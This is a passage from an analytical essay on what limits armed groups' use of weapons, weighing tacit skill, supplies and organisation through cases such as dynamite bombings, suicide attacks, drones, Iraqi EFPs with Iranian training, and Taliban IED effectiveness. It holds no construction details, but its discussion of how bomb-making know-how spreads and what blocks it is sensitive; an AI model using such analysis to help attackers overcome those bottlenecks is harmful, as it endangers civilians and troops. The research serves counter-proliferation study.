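This evidence doesn't show whether the knowledge that failed groups lacked could have been written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into explicit form. The main objection to the practice view is that the missing knowledge may not have been written down yet. In that case, a better manual or a video could supply it, and the group's real shortage was good instructions. More text won't help if the knowledge can't be written down.

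The banister rail is an example of the first kind, because a physicist who knew that rough electrodes would do could tell anyone else in a sentence. Riding a bicycle belongs to the second, because riders learn to balance through hours of practice. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, call this bodily kind "somatic". Collins has also described a collective kind, which belongs to a society rather than to any one person, according to a review by Taber (2013). The street smarts Kenney describes seem closest to this. A foreigner can memorise rules about how people behave in London and still misjudge a particular conversation.

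Collins himself came to think that better writing could help. For about twenty years, Western physicists failed to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire, a dispute that Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes as a small cold war between laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examines how they eventually succeeded. It stresses personal contact, but also suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would make such results easier to repeat.

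Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine and learn to use it. Nobody had to put the technician's skill into words. After a change like this, an armed group would be limited by the equipment it could buy rather than by its lack of practice.

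One success with text alone shows that the text was enough for that person and task, but a failure doesn't show which kind of knowledge was missing, since a better manual might have worked. Collins saw a chance to look for such a success in 1974, when a journal published an unusually thorough article on building the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it. Its physicists first phoned the article's authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were really correct, and they changed their plans after the call. So even a very detailed article left them with a doubt, though a conversation was enough to resolve it.

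An experiment could separate these possibilities using a harmless task, such as building that laser. Researchers would randomly assign novices to four groups, all with the same parts and number of attempts. The first group would get an ordinary published article, and the second would get the best manual and videos that experts could produce. The third would get the same manual plus an expert who could answer questions by text but could not see or touch the work, and the fourth would have the expert in the room. If the better manual closed most of the gap with the fourth group, the missing knowledge had simply not been written down. If only the expert answering by text closed it, the knowledge could be put into words, but the manual's authors had not foreseen what novices would need to ask. If novices in every group failed at first and improved at a similar rate with each attempt, practice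 itself was the limit, and neither documents nor teachers could do much to replace it. Laboratory trials with AI models already make part of this comparison, but they rarely give novices enough attempts to show how quickly they would improve through practice alone.

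## The case that supplies and organisation are the limit

A group can have a correct manual and an experienced builder and still lack parts, money or somewhere safe to work. Some researchers think such shortages limit groups more than ignorance does. In their view, knowledge spreads quickly through books, news reports and former members, so most groups soon know roughly the same things. The groups still differ in what they can buy and store, whom they can pay, and whether their members can work together on something new.

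### Dynamite and its factories

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and the mining and railway industries soon wanted a lot of it. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin writes that ordinary people could buy explosives at a hardware store or by post. Dynamite cost 36 cents a pound in Oregon. Cronin calls this "open" innovation, in which the public can buy a new technology and find new uses for it, often without fully understanding it. Governments keep "closed" technologies, such as nuclear weapons, to themselves. Nobel had already solved the hardest technical problem for bombers, which was making a powerful explosive stable enough to handle, so they could buy dynamite without knowing how to make it.

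Cronin's book *Power to the People* collects data on where people used dynamite. According to Hammes's (2020) review, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Anarchist newspapers and pamphlets circulated worldwide, so the clustering of bombings near factories suggests that access to explosives was a tighter limit than access to information.

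However, factories and bombings may both have clustered near cities and mines. Explosives makers wanted to be close to their customers, and Hagley's *The DuPont Company's Entry into the Dynamite Business Out West* traces the American high-explosives industry to San Francisco companies that served mining and railway building. Bombers wanted to be close to the politicians, police and employers they hated. A circle with a radius of 150 miles also covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales combined. If 80 per cent of a country's people lived within 150 miles of a factory, about 80 per cent of its bombings would probably happen there even if the factories made no difference.

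Hammes mentions no adjustment for population or mining, and the headline figure can't show whether the pattern would hold after one. *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of the book (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), reports that Cronin published the datasets online, so other researchers can check. They could compare cities of similar size at different distances from a factory, or the same city before and after a factory opened nearby. Even these comparisons would not completely isolate the effect of supplies, because miners and factory workers knew how to handle explosives, so a town near a factory had more skilled people as well as more dynamite.

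The distances are also measured from the factory to the explosion, which may be far from the people who planned it. *The Dynamiters* (Whelehan, 2012) describes a group of Irish nationalists based in New York who bombed public buildings in Britain in the 1880s. They used homemade bombs, so a nearby factory may not have mattered much to them.

Regulation provides a better test, because a law can restrict sales of dynamite without changing what people know about using it. Hammes reports that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In the United States, which did not regulate, anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. This contrast supports the supply view, although politics and policing also differed between Europe and the United States. Hammes adds that the American bombings continued until the country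 dealt with their social causes, so the number of people motivated to carry out bombings also mattered.

Cronin's other main case is the Kalashnikov rifle, which is so simple that fighters need little instruction. The Soviet Union guarded it closely at first, but by the 1960s factories in several allied countries were making it. Cronin cites figures showing that rebels won about 35 per cent of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin acknowledges that the rifle was not the only reason for this rise. In the later period, the European empires also ended and the superpowers gave rebels a great deal of aid.

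Both weapons are extreme successes, and Avant, a reviewer, asked why Cronin had chosen them. Cronin replied that the book was not intended as a randomised study of all lethal technologies, and that it also discusses explosives that failed to catch on. But finding the bottleneck would also require studying places where dynamite was plentiful and nobody used it as a weapon.

### Horowitz on old and new groups

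Cheap supplies don't help a group that can't reorganise to use them. In his theory of "adoption capacity", the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change. Rich actors adopt expensive innovations first. When an innovation is cheap but disrupts established routines, new organisations have the advantage.

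Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, tested the theory on suicide attacks. The equipment for an attack costs little, about $150 by one widely quoted estimate. But a group that adopts the method has to change how it recruits and trains, and accept the certain death of some of its members. Commanders in an older group may owe their status to other methods and can block the change. PIRA, for example, judged its operations partly by whether its members stayed safe.

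Horowitz started with a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, partly to remove groups that existed only in name. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The main factor was a group's age, and others included its motivation, its links to al-Qaeda, and whether it came from Lebanon or Israel and the Palestinian territories.

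Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adoption fell with age, from between 50 and 60 per cent in the first five years to 27 per cent at fifteen years and 15 per cent at twenty-two. Horowitz's coefficients imply that each extra year cut a religious group's odds of adopting by about 10 per cent. Among other groups the probability was below 10 per cent at every age, and its decline with age was not statistically significant. The finding that old groups adopt less therefore applies mainly to religious ones, nearly all of which were Islamic.

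Horowitz's argument leaves a role for knowledge. Before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa, al-Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hizballah, even though it already had money, weapons and committed members. Horowitz calls what they sought tacit knowledge, and thinks the difficult part was organisational rather than mechanical. In his full model, groups with a strong link to al-Qaeda had about six times the odds of adopting. That fits the practice view almost as well as the organisation view, since know-how travels through personal contact under both. But groups that had already decided to adopt may have sought out such contacts, which would make the links partly a result of the decision.

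### What "age" measured

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the same case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support Horowitz's theory. Their most damaging point, which they repeat in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), is that Horowitz calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group no longer existed by then. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later therefore counts as 23 years old, although it never had time to develop rigid routines.

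This measure really records when a group began. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide attacks, 18 formed after 11 September 2001, when the method was famous and some new groups may have formed to use it. Horowitz also listed the adopting groups' ages at first use, and even the early adopters tended to be young. That list helps his case a little, but it leaves out the groups that never adopted the method, so it can't show that young groups were more likely to adopt it. According to Gilli and Gilli, Horowitz later tried another measure of age and dropped groups that had ended before 1987. They replied that these changes still did not separate flexible groups from groups that started in a different era.

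Gilli and Gilli preferred to measure flexibility by size, because the business research behind the theory says that large firms struggle with disruptive change. Larger groups were no less likely to adopt suicide attacks, and in some models they were more likely. Gilli and Gilli also objected that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt as unable to. They found that groups facing armies with more armoured vehicles per soldier were more likely to use suicide attacks, perhaps because ordinary attacks on such armies fail. Horowitz pointed out that armoured vehicles are a crude measure of how well a state protects its buildings, but the objection does not depend on that measure, because a group may not adopt a method simply because it has no use for it. Another explanation is cultural. Braun and Genkin argue in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (2014) that collectivist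 values make it easier to recruit attackers.

In Horowitz's study, 192 of the 233 groups never used the method, though it was cheap and widely publicised. The study is good evidence that such a method can spread very unevenly, but much weaker evidence that old routines were the reason.

### Advanced drones and cheap ones

Gilli and Gilli think that organisation limits the spread of some weapons. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they questioned the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. They distinguished the challenge of producing a weapon from that of adopting it. Producing an advanced military drone takes an aerospace industry that can integrate engines, sensors and secure communications. Adopting it takes trained crews, maintenance staff, bases, and analysts who can interpret the footage. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were "significantly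 exaggerated".

*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) responds to claims that drones could shift military power around the world, and its argument is mainly about the balance of power between states. That argument still holds up fairly well for large, long-range aircraft, because an armed group can't easily build one or run the network that supports it.

Small commercial drones have made much of the argument about production outdated. Their manufacturers have already solved the problems of stable flight, video and radio control, so the Islamic State did not have to build an aerospace industry to fly drones. Hammes writes that by 2017 the group was using a mix of cheap commercial and homemade drones, and at one point flew 70 missions in 24 hours, which almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving.

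The group still depended on other people's factories and needed an international purchasing network to get their products. Ukraine's workshops likewise rely heavily on Chinese parts. The adoption half of the argument has also lasted better. Anyone can fly one small drone after some practice, but flying dozens a day takes pilots, repairs, replacements and someone to decide where to send the drones. Gilli and Gilli co-wrote *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, but it came out in the spring of 2022, before small FPV drones became central to the fighting in Ukraine.

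### When knowledge widens supply

As *The WMDP Benchmark* argued, knowledge can ease a shortage. A person who knows what can replace a missing part has more places to look. A baker who can't find yeast is stuck only if they know no other way to make dough rise. Suppose a shop has each raising agent in stock on 30 per cent of days, independently of the others. A baker who can use only yeast can bake on 30 per cent of days. A baker who can use three agents can bake on about 66 per cent, because all three are missing on about 34 per cent of days (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The shop's stock is the same for both bakers. An observer who saw the first baker leave without yeast would blame a shortage, though a page of advice on other raising agents would have helped.

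So when a group fails because it lacks a part, the underlying problem may be that nobody knew of an alternative. Dynamite, for example, had many imitators. Brown, another of the book's reviewers, quotes Cronin's count of as many as 125 varieties, and a buyer who knew that several would do the same job had more sellers to choose from.

But knowing three alternatives is little better than knowing one if the authorities restrict them all together or one shop sells them all. A substitute may also behave differently from the original, so the group needs more practice to use it. Some inputs, such as the nuclear material in a nuclear weapon, have no realistic substitute. Breivik had hundreds of manuals and still did not get enough material for three bombs.

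Researchers could test how much this matters by tracking attacks after a government restricts a product. If attacks fall and then recover as word of a replacement spreads, a lack of knowledge had been keeping supplies short. If attacks stay low for years even though descriptions of the alternatives are easy to find, more information probably wouldn't end the shortage.

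## How roadside bomb designs spread in Iraq

If a weapon spreads between groups with no personal contact, people must be able to learn it from documents, copy it from examples or work it out themselves. If it spreads only between groups that know each other, they are probably also passing on something else, such as training or parts. The Iraq war is a good case for distinguishing these two patterns because some of the armed groups there fought each other as well as the Americans. IEDs caused 60 per cent of American deaths in the war, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks.

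### Suicide bombing and seven kinds of IED

In the Tufts University doctoral dissertation *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns*, Knoll (2016) asked whether the internet had changed how weapons and tactics spread among armed groups. In earlier periods, innovations had usually passed between people who already had some social connection, even as messages travelled faster. Knoll examined whether groups without such a connection had begun to learn from each other.

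Knoll used qualitative methods to trace how each innovation passed from group to group, identify the overall pattern, and compare a case from before the internet era with one from within it. The earlier case was suicide bombing between 1981 and 2000, which passed between groups that shared a social network in 11 of 12 instances. The later case was the Iraq war from 2003 to 2011, in which Knoll followed seven types of IED and treated each as a separate innovation. The simpler devices spread between social networks and across geographic distance, while the more complex ones stayed within networks, as suicide bombing usually had.

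If Knoll is right, a new group could adopt a simple bomb without a teacher, but a complex one required something that only contacts could provide. Comparing simple and complex devices is more useful here than comparing periods, because suicide bombing spread between countries over two decades, whereas the seven IEDs spread within one country in less than nine years. Even without the internet, an insurgent in Baghdad could see the damage a rival's bomb had done to a vehicle in the next street.

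Suicide bombing may also not be comparable to a simple IED, since Horowitz considers it cheap but difficult to organise. If it belongs with the complex devices, then complex methods stayed within networks both before and after the internet. Knoll would then have no simple weapon from before the internet to compare with simple IEDs, and couldn't rule out that they had always spread between strangers.

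A shared network doesn't prove that the method spread through it, either. Hizballah trained members of Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement, but Horowitz notes that Hamas also imitated a tactic it knew from reports about the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka.

### What counts as complex, and as contact

Knoll's result depends on which devices the dissertation counts as complex and which groups it counts as being in contact, so readers should check both judgements before relying on it. "Complex" could mean that a device has many parts, needs precise work, takes a long time to learn or uses parts that are hard to buy. A device can be complex in one of these ways and simple in another, and each suggests a different bottleneck. The reasoning would also be circular if a researcher called a device complex partly because few groups managed to copy it, since complex devices would then spread less by definition.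 Having engineers rank the devices by complexity before anyone looks at who used them would help prevent this.

Contact between groups is harder to judge, because insurgents hid their connections. When researchers miss a link between two groups, a device appears to have spread between them without contact. This error probably affects simple devices more, because American investigators put a lot of effort into the networks behind the most dangerous bombs, and those links are more likely to be on record. Uneven records could therefore explain part of the contrast.

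Seven devices is also a very small sample, so a single disputed classification could turn a fairly convincing pattern into a weak one. Suppose that three devices were complex, four were simple, and only the three complex ones stayed within networks. If complexity had no effect on how devices spread, a match that good would happen by chance one time in 35. If one of those three devices was really simple, the group that stayed within networks would contain two complex devices and one simple one, and chance alone would put both complex devices in that group one time in seven.

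### How a simple design could reach strangers

A simple design could appear in unconnected groups for several reasons, only some of which involve written instructions. Insurgents could have watched videos of attacks, examined a captured bomb or reinvented the device themselves. People with similar military training and materials who face the same enemy may well arrive at the same simple idea.

These explanations should leave different traces. Designs invented independently will probably share the features the task requires and differ in the rest. People who copy tend to repeat even choices that serve no purpose, as when a pupil copies another's spelling mistake in an exam. Someone working from a video will reproduce what the camera showed but may get the inside wrong, while someone with a good manual should get both right. Knowing which groups had a device, and when, isn't enough to tell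 these explanations apart.

Whether written instructions were the bottleneck depends partly on how the designs spread. If groups reinvented a device, or learned enough by looking at one, a better manual would have added little. If a manual did help, it may have been enough only because many Iraqi insurgents had served in the army or the security services, and a novice might have needed more than a manual.

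Two groups could also have learned from people who used to work together. In 2005 Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist who was then a fellow at the US Office of Naval Research, argued that most of the insurgency's expert bomb-makers had belonged to Saddam Hussein's intelligence service. Before the war the service had designed IEDs in its own laboratory and written manuals on using them. Other officers had scattered across the country during the invasion to lead an insurgency in small cells. Two such cells might have used the same design without any contact after 2003, because their members had learned it in the same place. The design would then seem, to a researcher mapping insurgent groups, to have spread between groups with no connection.

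### McFate's case for finding the makers

McFate thought that the insurgents had only a few expert bomb-makers. Her main evidence was how quickly the bombs became more sophisticated from September 2003, which she took as a sign that experts had joined the work and that bomb-making had become a specialised job. The British Army had similarly concluded that a small number of experts were designing and mass-producing the devices.

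Capturing or killing a bomb maker would remove years of experience that written instructions could not easily replace. The people who planned attacks and planted the bombs depended on the maker, so several members of each cell had to know who the maker was. McFate recommended capturing cell members rather than killing them where possible, because they could identify the maker.

The speed of improvement plausibly suggests that central experts were involved, but the evidence is weak, because many groups could have improved at the same time by learning from their own attacks. Specialisation doesn't prove that skill was scarce, either. A group may have one bomb-maker because dividing the work is efficient, even if other members could soon take over. The importance of practice depends on how long a group needs to replace a maker it has lost, and how badly its bombs perform in the meantime. Practice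 is a serious limit if a replacement takes a year to become competent, but if the next bombs work just as well, arresting the maker has achieved little.

McFate also wrote that looted army stores had given the insurgents enough explosives to last many years. That makes her argument about skill more convincing for Iraq, because a group with plenty of explosives is more likely to be short of something else. It also makes Iraq unusual, since most armed groups can't count on a collapsed army's stores.

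### Who taught and supplied the Shia militias

The most demanding roadside weapons of the war were explosively formed penetrators (EFPs), which could pierce armour that stopped ordinary IEDs. US officials linked them to Iran's Qods Force, the part of the Revolutionary Guards that supports armed groups abroad. Shia militias were the main users, whereas McFate wrote mostly about Sunni insurgents.

*Karcher v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes this support in detail. American soldiers and their families had sued Iran over 92 attacks between 2004 and 2011, and the judge examined seven of them at trial. According to the ruling, Hizballah first used EFPs in 1998, against Israeli forces in southern Lebanon, and they appeared in Iraq in 2004. Iran supplied finished weapons and parts, and the Qods Force and Hizballah trained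 Iraqi militiamen. Some of Hizballah's habits from Lebanon also reappeared in Iraq, which suggests that Iraqis learned from Hizballah as well as receiving hardware, although they could have picked up some habits by imitation.

Iran provided money and organisation too. The US military estimated that by August 2007 Iran was giving some of the militias funding and equipment worth between $750,000 and $3 million a month. A retired American general, Michael Oates, testified that the Revolutionary Guards had created one militia, Kata'ib Hizballah, from nothing. So instructions, practice, supplies and organisation all came from Iran.

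CTC, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy, described the training in a 2008 study based largely on interrogations of captured militiamen. A basic course lasted about 20 days, and candidates had to be able to read and write. More advanced courses prepared people to lead. Iraqis often preferred Hizballah's instructors to Iranian ones because the Lebanese spoke Arabic and treated them with more respect, so a manual in good Arabic would have solved only the language problem.

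Some experienced trainees then learned to teach. Several prisoners described a group of 16 men who made repeated trips to Iran in 2006 and 2007. Four specialised in EFPs, and the rest in other weapons or in tactics. They gave practice lessons and got feedback from their instructors and each other, so that they could go home and train others. CTC says this would make the militias less dependent on travel to Iran and help Iran hide its role.

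This kind of programme makes McFate's advice harder to apply, because a group that trains teachers can replace the people it loses. American forces captured several of the 16, but those men may already have passed on what they knew. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also heard that one militia, Asa'ib Ahl al-Haq, kept up a fairly high rate of attacks while its leader and his brother were detained. The two men were commanders rather than bomb-makers, so this is only indirect evidence. The militia also still had an outside sponsor, which a local cell that lost its only bomb-maker might not have.

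### The dispute over Iran's role

American officials struggled to agree on what they could prove about Iran's role. In February 2007 the government delayed a briefing on Iranian weapons because, as the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, explained, "we thought the briefing overstated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Can’t Yet Prove Iran Link to Iraq Strife*. When officials in Baghdad gave a briefing, they blamed the Iranian government. VOA reported that General Peter Pace, the most senior American officer, then told reporters that the devices came from Iran but that he could not say the Iranian government knew about them. According to Daragahi and Gerstenzang's *Tehran’s Role in Iraq Unclear, U.S. Now Says*, officials settled on the narrower claim that the Qods Force was involved but nobody knew who had given the order.

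Where people built the devices matters more for understanding what limited the militias than who gave the order. In January 2007 a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman, Sean McCormack, whether there was evidence that Iran was manufacturing them. He replied that Iran didn't need to, because "you can bring the know-how" and train people in Iraq. Common Dreams (2008) takes this as a sign that the State Department doubted the claims about Iranian factories. McCormack may only have been avoiding the question, but as he suggested, Iran could have sent teachers instead of weapons.

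Iran denied arming the militias and said that Iranian weapons in Iraq were left over from the war of 1980 to 1988 or had come from the open market. CTC reports that in the first five months of 2008, American specialists examined 166 finds that included Iranian munitions. They dated 85 to 2003 or later and 28 to earlier years, and could not date the other 53. At least half of the finds therefore can't be leftovers from the 1980s. But a production date doesn't show who bought a weapon or how it reached Iraq, so the dates are weaker evidence against the open-market explanation. CTC also warns that American officials had weakened their case with claims they could not support, at a time when false claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had already made people suspicious.

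Courts later ruled against Iran, but without fully testing the evidence. Iran did not appear in *Karcher*, so nobody called witnesses in its defense, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied what it called "rather liberal" rules of evidence. In May 2026 another judge of the same court found Iran liable for supporting the groups behind 96 attacks in Iraq between 2003 and 2017, according to Willkie (2026), the law firm that represented the victims. Overall, the evidence for Iranian parts and training is fairly strong, but the evidence on how much each contributed is much weaker.

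### Separating the parts from the teaching

An expert witness in the *Karcher* case said that only a trained engineer could make an EFP. Two electrical and two mechanical engineers had needed two months just to build a model for the trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned that if he was right, an ordinary militiaman could not be expected to make one alone. Even if militias lacked this skill, they did not need it when they received the finished weapon or its most difficult parts, because factory workers had already done the skilled work. The same gap could therefore be seen as a shortage of skill or of supplies, depending on whether someone was trying to build the weapon or buy it.

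Timing could help separate the two, but the accounts conflict. A former Revolutionary Guards general cited by CTC said that high-level training began only in 2007. EFPs had appeared in Iraq three years earlier, so if he is right, the militias first used them with much less training. But the captured militiamen described advanced courses in 2006, and some instruction may have gone unrecorded inside Iraq.

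Knoll's finding about complex devices can be roughly checked against where the militias used EFPs. CTC counts 623 EFP incidents in 2007, including bombs that soldiers found before they exploded. About two-thirds were in Baghdad, and most of the others were in the largely Shia south. There were none in Anbar, the western province at the centre of the Sunni insurgency, although Sunni insurgents also had reason to want a weapon that worked against armour. Some of them had begun to cooperate with the Americans by then, which reduced attacks of every kind. Even so, EFPs had been in use for about three years, and seeing their effects had evidently not been enough for Sunni groups to adopt them widely.

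That fits Knoll's finding, but it doesn't show that the Sunni groups lacked tacit knowledge. Iran had little reason to arm them. If it sent parts only to its allies, EFPs would have stayed within Shia networks even if anyone with the parts could have used them after reading a short manual.

The most useful cases would be groups that had either Iranian training or Iranian parts, but not both. If trained militiamen had kept making working EFPs after losing their Iranian supplies, parts would not have been the limit. American officers worried that the militias would start producing EFPs locally, but expected them to use Iranian equipment, so even that would not have been a clear test. If a group without Iranian training had captured a stock of parts and soon used them as well as the trained militias did, the training could not have mattered much.

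## Why roadside bombs in Afghanistan stayed effective

A correct manual can stop being useful if the enemy learns to defeat the weapon it describes. The war in Afghanistan is a good test of how much this matters. The United States and its allies spent years and billions of dollars trying to defeat the Taliban's IEDs, so the bombs should have worked less and less often if the Taliban had kept following the same instructions.

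Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2017), in *Insurgent Learning*, looked for such a decline in declassified American military records of 94,679 IED events between January 2006 and November 2014. A bomb exploded in 36,681 of these events, and troops found and cleared a planted bomb in another 43,420, so about 46 per cent of planted bombs exploded. The remaining 14,578 events were discoveries of stored bombs or materials.

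That share barely changed. After allowing for differences between areas and seasons, it rose by an estimated 0.2 percentage points or so a year for planted bombs. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly two points over the whole period to a rise of five. A second method found a small but statistically significant rise, equivalent to going from 37 to 40 per cent. Neither result is what we would expect if the bombs were becoming obsolete.

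The bombs that exploded also stayed about as dangerous to coalition troops. If 30 per cent of explosions aimed at these troops caused a casualty in 2006, an estimated 32.5 per cent did in 2014, a difference that could easily be chance. The casualty rate across all targets rose, mainly because the Taliban increasingly hit Afghan forces. About 75 per cent of explosions that hit Afghan army units without foreign support caused casualties, compared with about 50 per cent for units that had coalition advisers and their equipment.

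### How instructions go out of date

According to Trebbi and colleagues, the United States spent about $4 billion a year on research and development against IEDs, plus $50 billion on IED-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. In a 2013 PRI interview, Washington Post reporter Greg Jaffe gave a figure of $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year, including $19 million for protective underwear. The two annual figures may not cover the same things or the same years.

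Some of this equipment worked at first. Canadian troops brought armoured vehicles to Kandahar that could withstand the Taliban's usual bombs, but the Taliban noticed and changed their method, and the new bombs destroyed the vehicles. Troops also received large numbers of detectors. The Taliban then made their bombs harder to find, and the Americans brought in a different kind of sensor. A manual written before either change would have described a bomb that had worked, but a reader who followed it exactly would have built one that the enemy now knew how to defeat.

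How quickly instructions go out of date depends on the target. Afghan forces generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, so a design that no longer threatened an American armoured vehicle could still kill Afghan police. Civilians in a crowd usually have no countermeasures. An old manual may therefore remain useful to a lone attacker long after it is obsolete for an insurgent fighting a modern army.

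### A model of the contest

Trebbi and colleagues describe the war as a contest between two stocks of capability, one for attack and one for defence. In each period, a side has whatever it kept from the previous period, plus what it learned from its opponent's stock, plus new investment. For the insurgents this is

Aₜ = αAₜ₋₁ + γDₜ₋₁ + Iₜ

where A is the insurgents' capability, D is the government's, α is the share that carries over, γ is how much the insurgents learn from each unit of the government's capability, and I is new investment. The government has a matching equation with its own learning rate, ρ. The insurgents' chance of success is A / (A + D).

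Suppose the insurgents start with 40 units and the government with 60, so 40 per cent of attacks succeed. Each side keeps half its stock and learns 0.2 units from every unit the other side had. The insurgents then invest 8 and the government 22.

| | Kept | Learned | Invested | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Government | 30 | 8 | 22 | 60 |

The success rate is still 40 per cent, although the government invested nearly three times as much. If the insurgents had learned nothing, they would have had 28 units and the rate would have fallen to 32 per cent. If the government had invested nothing, it would have had 38 units and the rate would have risen to 51 per cent. Trebbi and colleagues therefore say a flat rate doesn't prove the American money was wasted.

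In the model, if a group never updates its manual and its capability stays at 40 while the government's doubles to 120, the group's success rate falls from 40 to 25 per cent, even though it builds the same bomb.

The model is less useful for measuring how fast the Taliban learned. In the two-period version that Trebbi and colleagues solve, each side plans its spending in advance, and the success rate stays constant only if ρ divided by γ equals the square of the ratio of government to insurgent resources. A government with ten times the insurgents' resources would have to learn 100 times as much from each unit of its opponent's capability. So a flat rate doesn't imply that the insurgents learned faster. This version also makes the final success rate equal to the insurgents' share of the two sides' combined resources. A rate of 46 per cent would then mean the Taliban had about 85 per cent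 as many resources as the forces they were fighting, which is absurd. The equations set out the argument clearly, but they shouldn't be used to estimate the parameters from the data.

### Other explanations for a flat rate

In the example, the insurgents learned 12 units and invested 8. If they had learned nothing but invested 20, perhaps because a foreign sponsor sent better parts, they would still have had 40 units and the same success rate. A steady success rate is therefore consistent with no learning at all, or with learning from a document, a teacher or their own failed attacks.

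Trebbi and colleagues attribute the worldwide growth in the use of IEDs to online blueprints and cheaper inputs, but they don't test either claim because they have no data on who read the blueprints or what the inputs cost. They also argue that the Taliban's rate of learning was probably stable, because the Taliban and their allies had decades of experience and promoted bomb-makers on merit. That explanation seems to point to practice and organisation more than to blueprints.

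The Taliban may also have kept the rate up by planting more bombs. Farrell's *Unbeatable* (2018), a study of the Taliban based partly on interviews with its members, reports that troops in Helmand province detected about 100 IEDs a month in late 2008 and more than 450 in the summer of 2009. The British had six bomb disposal teams there at the start of that period and 14 by late 2009. The number of bombs per team therefore roughly doubled, and overstretched teams could have missed more of them even if the designs had not improved.

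Another possibility is that the defence got weaker. Trebbi and colleagues had no full record of which countermeasures troops used and where, so they assumed that investment in countermeasures rose until the end of the war. But in the later years, Afghan forces with much less equipment were replacing coalition troops. If coalition troops got better at finding bombs while Afghan forces did a growing share of the searching, the national rate could have stayed flat without much innovation by the Taliban.

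Better record-keeping could also have hidden a fall in the detonation rate. Trebbi and colleagues expect that the military recorded a larger share of explosions as time went on, which would push the recorded rate up and could keep it flat even as the real rate fell.

In *How the IED Won*, Shell (2017), a US Navy bomb disposal officer who served in both wars, writes that the share of bombs troops found and cleared rose from 40 per cent in the earliest months to 60 per cent by the end of 2011. This conflicts with the flat trend, but the two accounts cover different periods, and Shell's ends before Afghan forces took the lead. The share also depends on what counts as a find. In Trebbi and colleagues' data, troops cleared 54 per cent of planted bombs, or 61 per cent if stored bombs and materials are included.

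A different measure seems at first to show the insurgents getting better. In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) studied the gaps between days on which insurgents killed coalition troops in a province. They found that the nth gap was roughly the first gap divided by n to the power b, where b varied around 0.5. If b is exactly 0.5 and the first gap is 100 days, the fourth is 50 days and the hundredth is 10. Manufacturers and surgical teams often improve along similar curves.

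Johnson and colleagues explain this curve as an arms race in which the insurgents' lead over the military grows or shrinks by one step at a time, as if decided by a coin toss. After n tosses the typical lead is about the square root of n, which gives b = 0.5. Coin tosses involve no learning, so a pattern they can reproduce is weak evidence of learning and no evidence about its source. The gaps between fatal days would also shrink if insurgents planted more bombs of the same quality. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to produce a curve. Johnson and colleagues interpret the others as places where the military was ahead, but some may have had little fighting for other reasons.

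### Winter, training and lost bomb-makers

Seasonal changes in the detonation rate are better evidence of where the Taliban's capability came from than the overall trend is. The rate dipped every winter, when nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan. Trebbi and colleagues think it dipped because the people best at making and planting bombs had gone. The fighters who stayed could presumably have used the same written instructions, so the dip suggests that skilled people mattered. But snow also closed the mountain passes, which would have interrupted supplies, and the weather may have changed how troops patrolled.

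In Panjwai, a district of Kandahar province, the share of planted bombs that exploded also fell, from more than half in 2007 to about a quarter by 2012 or 2013. The ones that did explode were as deadly as before, so the bomb-makers had apparently not lost their skill. Trebbi and colleagues credit foot patrols, aid and a local population that had turned against the Taliban, since a planted bomb works only if the neighbours don't report it. The case shows that a group can become much less effective while keeping its technical knowledge. But they chose Panjwai because it was already a well-known success, so it can't show how often the same approach would work elsewhere.

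Farrell describes a large Taliban effort to organise and train fighters. The Taliban set up Mine Commissions in the Pakistani cities of Quetta and Peshawar to lead the expansion of IED use, and Taliban leaders ordered field commanders to undergo training and take regular advice. One commander said that units trained for 15 or 20 days every four months. Another said they had no secure place to train and had to keep moving. Farrell finds this more convincing than a third commander's account of new training centres. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, also describes mobile training teams and retraining as often as every four months, but it too relies on interviews with fighters in Helmand.

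Frequent retraining makes sense if methods keep changing. But sending out new written instructions would have cost less, so the Taliban's decision to pay for training suggests that it gave fighters something a document would not. Training may also have given the leadership more control over commanders who were used to fighting independently. Guests on an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast argue that the Taliban's success depended on recruiting, training and empowering skilled leaders of small units, and that social ties and material resources were not enough.

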